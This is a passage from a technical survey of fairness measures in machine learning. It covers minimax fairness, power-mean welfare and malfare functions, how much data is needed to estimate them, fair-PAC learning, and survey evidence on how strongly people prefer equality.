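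Another test involved predicting how many bicycles people in Seoul would rent, with each season treated as a group. Equalising errors made the predictions worse for winter and autumn and no better for the other seasons.

These comparisons are evidence against equal error rates. The comparison with ordinary training is more mixed, because overall error rose as the worst group's error fell. Diana and colleagues therefore also let the designer set a limit on group error and minimise overall error within it. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Cutting that rate to 0.05 raised overall error to 0.39, and cutting it to 0 raised overall error to 0.44. A pure minimax rule would require a rate of 0, which a classifier can always reach by predicting that no one will reoffend.

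### What it costs the other groups

Minimax fairness can make one group much worse off to help another slightly. Suppose one model has error rates of 0.30 and 0.10 in two equally large groups, and another has 0.295 and 0.29. The minimax rule selects the second, which lowers the worst-off group's error rate by half a percentage point and nearly triples the other group's. Malfare is lower for the second model only when p is above about 28.

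Because minimax fairness violates monotonicity, it can also rank two models equally when one of them is worse for a better-off group. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) notes that most earlier work on minimax error didn't specify how to break such ties, and proposes using leximin. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) instead requires that no other model be better than the chosen one for one group and at least as good for the rest. Neither remedy helps in the example above, because the worst-off group gains something there.

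Later work found that choosing minimax training over ordinary training may make no difference. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove that the two perform equally well for the worst-off group if the model is flexible enough and the features reveal which group each person belongs to. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for fairness, also reports that minimax methods can produce solutions indistinguishable from those of ordinary training.

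A flexible model that can tell the groups apart can fit each one separately, so it gives every group its lowest achievable risk at once. That model is then optimal under any monotone measure, whatever the value of p. The exponent matters only when lowering one group's risk raises another's, for example because the model is simple, the features hide group membership, or the decision-maker has a fixed number of places to give out. The Adult and COMPAS experiments used linear models, so they involved this trade-off. Where there is no trade-off, a group with a high error rate needs better data or features, and changing p won't help it.

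When groups do compete, the answer also depends on how we decide who is worst off. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages, and compares each model with a baseline that predicts the average income for everyone. Using age could improve on that baseline about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

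Minimax regret, a relative of minimax fairness, minimises the largest gap between a group's risk and the lowest risk it could have had. It achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers. For white workers the figure was −74%, meaning that their predictions became worse than the baseline. If, for example, the possible improvements were 10 for non-white workers and 1 for white workers, the remaining gaps would be about 1.8 and 1.7, so the rule would have made the two groups' gaps nearly equal.

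Han and colleagues instead maximise the smallest percentage of possible improvement that any group achieves, which gave both groups 57%. This is the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule that Matt and colleagues chose for solar panels. It guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, but the remaining gaps are now 4.3 and 0.43. Both rules give absolute priority to the worst-off group, but they differ in which group counts as worst off.

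### Learning p from decisions

A designer could try to infer the value of p that people already use from their past decisions, instead of choosing it on principle. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how. Someone who prefers utilities of (4, 4) to (1, 9) must have a p below 1/2, because the two options tie at that value. Further comparisons narrow the range. The paper's algorithm tries many values of p, finds the best weights for each, and keeps the combination that fits the decisions best.

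Pardeshi and colleagues tested the algorithm with data from an American nonprofit that distributes donated food. They used utility functions that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 people involved, including donors, volunteers and staff. But they set the "true" p themselves, generated noisy judgements from it, and checked whether the algorithm could recover it. The experiment shows that the method can work, but it didn't measure the p that the nonprofit's staff would endorse. One of the chosen values, 2.72, doesn't give a fair welfare function, because it is above 1. Estimates from pairwise choices varied more at the other value, −1.62, possibly because changing a negative p has less effect on how well the model fits.

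The method has a deeper limitation when the decisions are unfair, because a p learned from a biased institution reflects that institution's priorities, which the designer may want to change.

### Asking people directly

Surveys avoid that problem, but their results differ widely. In the survey by Layard and Oparina, which gave a p of 0.52 for life satisfaction, the estimate also varied between groups. It was 0.86 among people who rated their own lives 10 out of 10 and 0.47 among those at 2 or below, so the happiest people gave the least priority to the unhappy. It was 0.45 for people under 35 and 0.64 for those aged 55 and over.

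Even this moderate priority can change a decision. Layard and Oparina compare a policy that raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3 with one that raises the satisfaction of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second produces more total satisfaction, but the first is worth a third more when the gains are weighted by the median answers.

However, the estimate can't settle the dispute about zero. The lowest step in the survey was from 2 to 3, so nobody said how they would treat a person who has nothing.

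Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used gambles instead. They recruited 300 people in the UK and described five lives, which participants typically rated 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Acting as policymakers, participants chose between giving everyone the same life and a policy that would make most people better off and some worse off. The policy would affect them too, but they didn't know whether they would end up better or worse off.

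The median participant rejected a policy that moved one person in five down a step and everybody else up a step, but accepted it when only one in ten moved down. This was true at every point on the scale where nobody risked death. If we take a threshold between those odds, the answers imply a power mean with p of about −2 for people around 4 on the scale, −4 around 6 and −6 around 8, so no single power mean fits them all. Absolute differences seem to matter more than ratios, as they do in the Kolm family, but the survey offered so few odds that quite different preferences could produce the same answers.

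People also tend to overestimate small probabilities, which could make them look more averse to inequality than they are. In the study's largest estimate, equality was worth 1.76 points of average life satisfaction. After a standard correction for this tendency, no estimate was above 0.74 points.

Of the participants, 87% were averse to inequality in society and 79% to risk in their own lives, but 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk. If fairness were only prudence behind a veil of ignorance, as Heidari and colleagues assume, people should be equally averse to both. Neither attitude was related to political views.

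Participants were much more averse to gambles that involved death. Some refused even when only one person in a million would die. This is close to the zero barrier if zero stands for death, but it gives little support for treating a refused loan the same way.

Layard and Oparina report a similar split between methods in research on income. People's answers to questions about direct transfers from rich to poor imply a p between 0.5 and 0.9, while their choices between whole societies imply values from 0 to below −2. The questions about transfers thus tend to support strict monotonicity at zero, and the choices between societies tend to support the zero barrier. Part of the aversion to income inequality may reflect money being worth less to the rich.

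### How recent papers choose

Recent papers that use these functions rarely cite such evidence. In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a language model to maximise the geometric mean (p = 0) of two scores, one for the user's welfare and one for the model's. They justify this choice by noting that the mean is 0 if either score is 0 and that improving the higher score brings diminishing returns. The first property holds for every p up to 0 and the second for every p below 1, so p = −1 has both. Singling out p = 0 requires another reason, for example that the ranking doesn't change when one score is put in different units.

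Other papers do not fix a value of p. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) identifies the way of scoring ranked ballots that maximises expected welfare for each p. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) studies how to share limited capacity among people who want to overturn an algorithm's decision about them. In one experiment, moving from the plain total to strong priority for the worse-off reduced total welfare by only 3.4%. When the loss is that small, there is little need to justify an exact value of p.

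In other cases the best decision changes with p. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies how many questions a chatbot should ask before it guesses the rest of a user's preferences. More questions help people with unusual tastes but take up everyone's time. In a test using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the best number of questions was 4 at p = 1, 9 at p = −4 and 10 at p = −9. In the paper's theoretical model, the best number can rise and then fall back to 0 as p decreases, so a designer who tested only the plain average and the worst-off user could miss the values of p in between, where asking more questions is best.

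## Whether the measure can be estimated from data

The choice of p also affects how much data a designer needs. The axioms apply to each group's true risk or utility, but a designer can only estimate these from a sample, and a small sample can make an unfair model look fair. Suppose a designer tests 100 models on 20 people from a small group, and every model would misclassify 30% of the whole group. If the models' mistakes are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one model misclassifies no more than two of the 20. A designer who picks that model will expect an error rate of at most 10% for the group, when the true rate is 30%. The overfitting in the Adult experiment was a milder case of the same problem.

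### One bound for every malfare function

In the 2021 paper, Cousins proves that malfare is about as easy to estimate as the groups' risks. Take a random sample of m people from each of g groups, and let r be the largest possible loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the malfare of the sample differs from the true malfare by at most

r × √(ln(2g/δ)/(2m)).

For two groups and losses between 0 and 1, 220 examples per group are enough to estimate the measure with an error below 0.1 at 95% confidence. The bound doesn't depend on p or the weights, so 220 is enough for the plain average, p = 2 and minimax fairness.

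1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one group's average loss is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²/r²). The chance that any of the g groups is off by that much is at most g times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.
2. If no group's risk is off by more than ε, malfare isn't either. When p is at least 1, raising every risk by ε raises the power mean by at most ε, and by monotonicity smaller errors can't do more. For example, raising risks of 0.10 and 0.40 by 0.05 raises malfare at p = 2 by 0.044.

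Conditional value at risk has the same bound, because adding ε to every group's risk adds exactly ε to it.

The number of groups has little effect on how many examples each group needs. With two groups, an estimation error of 0.1 takes 220 examples from each, and with 100 groups it takes 415. Reducing the error to 0.01 with two groups takes about 22,000 from each. A second bound uses the variance of the losses and is tighter when mistakes are rare. If the classifier's error rate is at most 5% in both groups, 220 examples from each give an estimation error of about 0.05 instead of 0.1.

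Finding 220 members of a small group can still be difficult. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a designer needs a random sample of about 22,000 people. The test set in the Adult experiment had only about 47 Native Americans, so by this formula their error rate is uncertain by 0.24 in either direction.

The bound also assumes that the designer chose the model before seeing the data. A bound that covers N models at once has 2gN in place of 2g. For a million models and two groups, 910 examples per group are enough to keep every model's estimated malfare within 0.1 of its true value. The model with the lowest estimated malfare then has a true malfare within 0.2 of the lowest among the million.

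### Nash welfare and the nearly worthless coin

Estimating Nash welfare, the geometric mean, can require far more data. In an example from Cousins, everyone in group 1 has a utility of 1, while each person in group 2 has a utility of 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, Nash welfare is √q, which the designer wants to estimate to within 0.1.

1. If q is 0, welfare is 0, so the estimate must be no more than 0.1.
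2. If q is just above 0.04, welfare is just above 0.2, so the estimate must be more than 0.1.
3. A sample of m people from group 2 consists entirely of zeros in the first case, and does so with probability (1 − q)^m in the second. A designer who sees only zeros can't tell the cases apart, and any estimate will be wrong in one of them.
4. Keeping the chance of this below δ takes about ln(1/δ)/(4ε²) people, where ε is the permitted error. For 95% confidence, that is roughly 75.

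By the same argument, estimating q itself to within 0.1 takes only about 15 people. Both numbers are minimums, so we can't compare them directly with the 220 people that are always enough to estimate malfare.

The problem is much worse if group 2 has a small weight. With a weight of 0.1, welfare is q^0.1, which reaches 0.2 when q is about one in 10 million. Distinguishing that value of q from zero takes a sample of about 29 million people. With a weight of 0.01, it would take about 2 × 10⁷⁰ people, so no single sample size is enough for every weight.

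A group with a smaller weight needs more data because Nash welfare is 0 whenever any group's utility is 0, however small the group's weight. As that utility rises from zero, welfare climbs more steeply when the weight is smaller. At a utility of one in 10 million, welfare is 0.2 if the weight is 0.1 and 0.85 if the weight is 0.01.

The same change has little effect on malfare. The groups' error rates are 0 and 1 − q, so when q rises from 0 to one in 10 million, malfare at p = 2 falls by less than one ten-millionth. The two measures put zero in different places, so the near-worthless coin falls where welfare is sensitive to small changes but malfare is not.

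### Lipschitz and Hölder continuity

Mathematicians have standard terms for how sharply a function can change. Let d be the largest difference between any group's value in one list, u, and its value in another, u′. A measure M is Lipschitz continuous if, for some constant λ, every pair of lists satisfies

|M(u) − M(u′)| ≤ λ × d.

Hölder continuity is a weaker condition that replaces d with d^β, where β can be less than 1. If β is 1/2 and λ is 1, an error of 0.01 in a group's utility can cause an error of 0.1 in welfare. Halving the error in welfare then means cutting the error in utility to a quarter, which takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much under Lipschitz continuity.

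In the 2023 paper, Cousins works out which kind of continuity holds at each p. The results below are for utilities or losses between 0 and 1, and w is the smallest group's weight.

- **p ≥ 1 (malfare and the plain average).** The measure is Lipschitz continuous with λ = 1.
- **p between 0 and 1.** The measure is Hölder but not Lipschitz continuous, with λ = 1/p and β = p.
- **p = 0.** The measure is Hölder but not Lipschitz continuous, with λ = 1 and β = w. This bound also holds for the other welfare functions, so a designer can use it whenever it is the tighter one.
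- **p < 0.** The measure is Lipschitz continuous with λ = w^(1/p). For a smallest weight of 0.1, λ is 10 at p = −1 and 3.2 at p = −2.

Combining these results with Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of examples per group that is always enough. The table shows this number for two groups, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence.

| p | Equal weights | Smallest weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 220 | 220 |
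| 1/2 | 22,000 | 350,000 |
| 0 | 22,000 | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| −1 | 880 | 22,000 |
| −2 | 440 | 2,200 |
| −10 | 250 | 350 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and much smaller samples will often be enough. At p = 0 with a weight of 0.1, the coin example proves only that about 29 million examples are sometimes necessary. Still, the pattern matters when choosing among the stronger axioms. The finite ceiling requires p below 0, where welfare is Lipschitz continuous. Strict monotonicity at zero leads to the range between 0 and 1, where welfare is Lipschitz continuous only if p = 1.

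Estimation is difficult for p between 0 and 1 because the measure averages utilities within each group before raising each average to a power. Heidari and colleagues raise each person's benefit to the power first, so they only need to estimate an ordinary average. At p = 1/2, with benefits between 0 and 1, about 740 people in total are enough for an error of 0.1, regardless of the number of groups.

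Nash welfare (p = 0) is easier to estimate when utilities have a positive minimum. If nobody's utility can fall below 0.1, an error in the groups' utilities causes an error at most ten times as large in Nash welfare. But adding a constant to everyone's utility to create that minimum also changes the ranking of models.

### Fair-PAC learning

Valiant proposed the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) definition of learning in 1984. A class of models, such as linear classifiers, is PAC-learnable if a single algorithm can, for every population, find a model whose risk is within ε of the lowest in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples the algorithm uses may depend only on ε, δ and the complexity of the class.

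Cousins defines fair-PAC learning by replacing risk with malfare in the definition of PAC learning. The algorithm must work for any number of groups, any populations, any weights and any finite p of at least 1. The number of examples it uses may also depend on the number of groups, but not on the populations, the weights or p.

Every fair-PAC-learnable class is PAC-learnable, because ordinary learning is the case with one group. The converse holds in two situations. In the first, some model in the class has zero risk for every group, so the designer can train on an equal mixture of the g groups until the average risk is at most ε/g. No group's risk can then exceed ε, so malfare can't either. Cousins considers this case uninteresting because no group has to compromise.

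The second situation allows for conflict between groups but requires uniform convergence. With enough data, the average losses of all models must be simultaneously close to their true risks. If every model's estimated malfare is accurate to within ε/2, the model with the lowest estimate has a true malfare within ε of the best. For classification into a finite number of classes, with loss measured by counting errors, PAC-learnability implies uniform convergence and therefore fair-PAC learnability. The same is true of regression with bounded squared or absolute error. Cousins leaves open whether PAC-learnability implies fair-PAC learnability for losses where it doesn't imply uniform convergence.

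Training can be slow even with enough data. Cousins proves that training time grows only polynomially if the problem is convex and meets some regularity conditions, or if an algorithm can quickly list a small set of models that approximates the whole class. It is also an open question whether minimising malfare is ever fundamentally slower than minimising risk.

A fair-PAC guarantee also protects a small group less than its name suggests. Suppose a group has 1% of the weight, and the best model has an error rate of 10% in every group. At p = 1, a model that misclassifies 100% of the small group and 10% of everybody else has a malfare of 0.109, within 0.01 of the best. At p = 2, the same tolerance allows an error rate of up to 47% in the small group. A designer who wants to protect the group has to require a much smaller ε, raise p or give the group more weight.

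The 2023 paper extends the definition to welfare by letting the number of examples depend on the welfare function. Cousins proves that if uniform convergence requires a polynomial amount of data, so does maximising any one fair welfare function. However, the exponent in the polynomial can be 1/p when p is between 0 and 1, and 1/w when p is 0. For negative p, the amount of data depends on a power of w^(1/p), which grows without bound as p approaches 0. A single limit on the amount of data covers a whole family of welfare functions only if p stays a fixed distance from 0 and no group's weight is much smaller than an equal share.

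Progressive sampling lets a designer avoid collecting the worst-case amount of data in advance. It starts with a small sample, checks whether the estimate is precise enough, and enlarges the sample if it isn't. Each check adds a chance of error, so the designer has to divide δ among the checks. With twenty checks, a sample that starts at 100 examples per group and doubles each time can grow to more than 50 million per group. For two groups and 95% confidence overall, each check needs about 68% more data than a single check would, a modest increase in exchange for being able to stop early.

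### Ceilings on inequality

Putting a ceiling on an inequality index creates a different problem, because small estimation errors can change which models are allowed. In an example from Cousins, a designer wants the highest average utility among models whose index is within a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 0.10, and three models have average utilities of 1, 2 and 3 and indices of 0, 0.0999 and 0.1001. The second model is the right choice, but identifying it requires measuring the indices to within 0.0001. If the indices were even closer to the ceiling, the designer would need more data. Accepting a less precise estimate of utility wouldn't help, because the designer still wouldn't know which models meet the ceiling.

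This objection to ceilings is weaker than it looks. A designer who tolerates an index of 0.101 can use a much smaller sample, and few people would think an index of 0.1001 is unfair if 0.0999 isn't. The example still counts against rules that treat the ceiling as exact.

### The bandit simulation

Cousins tested the continuity results with a simulated one-armed bandit, a slot machine that gives each of two groups a random utility on every pull, and estimated the machine's welfare from the groups' average utilities. In the baseline, p was 0, the majority had a mean utility of 0.999 and a weight of 2/3, and the minority had a mean of 0.001 and a weight of 1/3. Utilities varied uniformly within 0.5 of the mean, and each estimate used 100 pulls. Cousins changed one parameter at a time, ran 5,000 trials, and recorded the range that contained the middle 68% of the estimates.

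The range of estimates narrowed as p moved away from 0 and widened sharply as the minority's mean utility or weight approached 0. Larger samples narrowed the range, but slowly. True welfare in the basic setting is 0.10. If the estimate of the minority's mean utility is one standard error too high, the welfare estimate is 0.31 with 100 pulls, 0.16 with 10,000 and 0.11 with a million.

Power means require utilities of zero or more, but in the simulation the minority's average after 100 pulls is negative almost half the time, because its payouts have a mean of 0.001 and vary by 0.5 either way. The paper doesn't explain how the simulation handles this. Two supplementary versions avoid the problem by keeping payouts between 0 and 1, and they gave similar results.

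In one of these versions, payouts are 0 or 1, the two groups have equal weights but mean payouts of 0.99 and 0.01, and each estimate uses 50 pulls. The minority has a 61% chance of getting nothing in those pulls, which makes the estimate 0. Otherwise the estimate is usually 0.14 or more. The true value is 0.10, so the designer almost never gets an estimate close to it.

These settings are deliberately extreme, and the simulation does not train a classifier or choose between options. It confirms the instability near zero but provides no evidence about how often real groups are near zero.

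### Uncertainty about small groups

Cousins (2022) argues in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* that a model can look fair in training and still be systematically biased against groups with little data. One remedy is to add a margin of error to each group's training risk before calculating malfare. For example, the margin might be 0.02 for a well-studied group and 0.15 for a group with little data.

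| | Training risks | Malfare at p = 2 | Risks plus margins | Malfare at p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.226 | 0.22, 0.40 | 0.323 |
| Model B | 0.26, 0.20 | 0.232 | 0.28, 0.35 | 0.317 |

The margins change the choice from A to B, which has a lower training risk for the poorly studied group. At p = 1, they would add the same amount to both models, so the choice would stay the same. The method gives priority to groups that researchers know little about. These are often disadvantaged minorities, but a small, privileged group would get the same priority.

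Another remedy is to collect data where it is most useful. Suppose a designer cares only about the worst-off group, and two groups have utilities of about 1 and 10. Once the second utility is known to within 9, more data on that group is pointless. For malfare, Cousins estimates that the value of one more example from a group is roughly proportional to

(w × margin/m) × (risk/malfare)^(p − 1),

where w is the group's weight and m is the number of examples the designer already has. With risks of 0.10 and 0.40 and everything else equal, an example from the second group is worth four times as much at p = 2. Margins shrink in proportion to 1/√m, so the best plan is to take about two and a half times as many examples from the second group. Neither equal samples nor samples in proportion to population would do that.

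Whether a designer can follow such a plan depends on how the data are collected. Cousins considers three cases: the designer samples at random from a mixed population, chooses which group to sample, or draws examples that each contain information about every group. For the second case, Cousins proposes an algorithm that repeatedly samples the group expected to reduce the upper bound on malfare the most relative to its sampling cost.

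The third kind of sampling occurs in reinforcement learning, where one action can produce a reward for each group. *Fair E3* (Cousins, Asadi and Littman, 2022) studies this setting. Rewards are utilities, so a designer who maximises a welfare function of them can face the difficulties near p = 0.

The bounds also apply to regret, which minimax regret compares across groups. Regret depends on two uncertain risks, so its error margins are twice as wide as those for a single risk, and estimating it to the same precision takes about four times as much data.

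### Sharing one model

Training a separate model for each group would remove the conflict between groups, but a group with little data would get an unreliable model. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) shows that sharing a model can reduce overfitting. A shared model must also perform well for the other groups, and their data rule out many models that might fit a small group's sample by chance.

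They measure the risk of overfitting by how closely the remaining models could fit random noise. In a simulated regression with 6,500, 3,000 and 500 examples from three groups, using the other groups' data reduced this measure from 0.183 to 0.135 for the smallest group and from 0.075 to 0.046 for the middle one. It barely changed for the largest group, from 0.047 to 0.046.

A second simulation compared shared and separate classifiers. The three groups supplied 75%, 20% and 5% of the training data, and the relationship between features and labels differed slightly between groups. Shared models almost always had lower test risk for the two smaller groups. The exception was at the largest sample size, where the smallest group had about 1,638 examples and did better with its own model.

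Cousins and colleagues built this simulation to show a case where pooling helps, so it can't show how often that happens. If two groups with the same features need opposite predictions, a shared linear model will predict poorly for at least one of them, however much data there is. The result qualifies the earlier finding that the choice of p is irrelevant for a flexible model that can tell groups apart. That finding assumes enough data to fit each group well. With less data, a small group's predictions depend partly on what suits the other groups, and p still matters.

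### Is an easy measure a fair one?

One objection is that ease of estimation has nothing to do with fairness. A measure that gives every model a score of 1 needs no data. A designer could also reduce the data a measure needs by leaving out the smallest group, which would make the measure less fair.

Cousins treats the good statistical behaviour of malfare as a sign that its definition is appropriate for machine learning. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that if a designer chooses a model using an estimate that is mostly noise, the chosen model may be far from the best one by the measure being estimated. Manski makes a related complaint in *Discourse on Social Planning under Uncertainty*, that economists have generally assumed planners know enough to find the best policy.

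This makes estimability a condition for using a measure, but a measure that fails this condition doesn't necessarily have the wrong values. The designer could collect more data on small groups or use margins of error, and may prefer either to changing p.

The coin example also suggests a moral objection to Nash welfare. When a group with a weight of 0.1 goes from no chance of a benefit to a chance of one in 10 million, welfare rises from 0 to 0.2. Someone who thinks this change matters that much has a reason to collect 29 million examples, but anyone who disagrees would object to the measure even if the data were easy to get.
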